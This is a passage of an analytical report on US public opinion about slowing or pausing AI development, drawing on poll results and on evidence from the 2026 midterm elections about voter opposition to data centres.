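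Competition with China gets less support when people rate priorities one by one. In October 2026, the AP-NORC poll found that slightly fewer than half of adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to want to compete with China, so an argument about China might reduce support for a slowdown more among them.

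Some supporters of a slowdown also see a downside to it. In Just Capital's poll, 40% of adults said it would be a major problem if the US lost technological or military dominance during a pause. At least 12% of adults must both think this and support slowing or pausing AI. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a slowdown if they knew it would put China in the lead, which would be a much harder test of their support than asking whether they generally prefer care to speed.

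### How much do voters care?

A pause can have majority support even when most people aren't very worried about AI. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that 51% of adults supported a pause, while 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. At least 23% of adults therefore supported a pause without worrying much about AI. Worry has probably increased since then.

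The midterm elections of November 2026 gave some evidence of how much voters cared, though most of it concerned data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks often share exit-poll interviews, so this may be the same result.

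Voters can call as many issues as they like a "major factor," so an issue can get that label without being a top priority. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by a group of survey researchers, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some were outright bans, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban on data centres, but its objection is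 sound, because having more than half of the victories in one state makes them weaker evidence of national opinion than the total suggests.

These votes are also weak evidence of whether people want a pause in AI development. A company that can't build a data centre in one Ohio county may build it in the next, or abroad, and train the same model there. The survey researchers had asked 1,000 adults in August why they held their views on data centres. Answering in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which is close to the argument for a pause, but most objections were to the data centres themselves.

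Rules can also make data centres more acceptable. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred a local ban to data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules. The rules also included job protections, such as retraining, so not everyone who changed their answer was thinking of safety.

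Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic traits. However, many Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view.

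Democrats had other advantages. About three-quarters of voters were dissatisfied with the direction of the country, and Trump's approval rating in the exit polls was 38%. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said before the election that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin report that an advocacy group found it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that his pause was "in name only".
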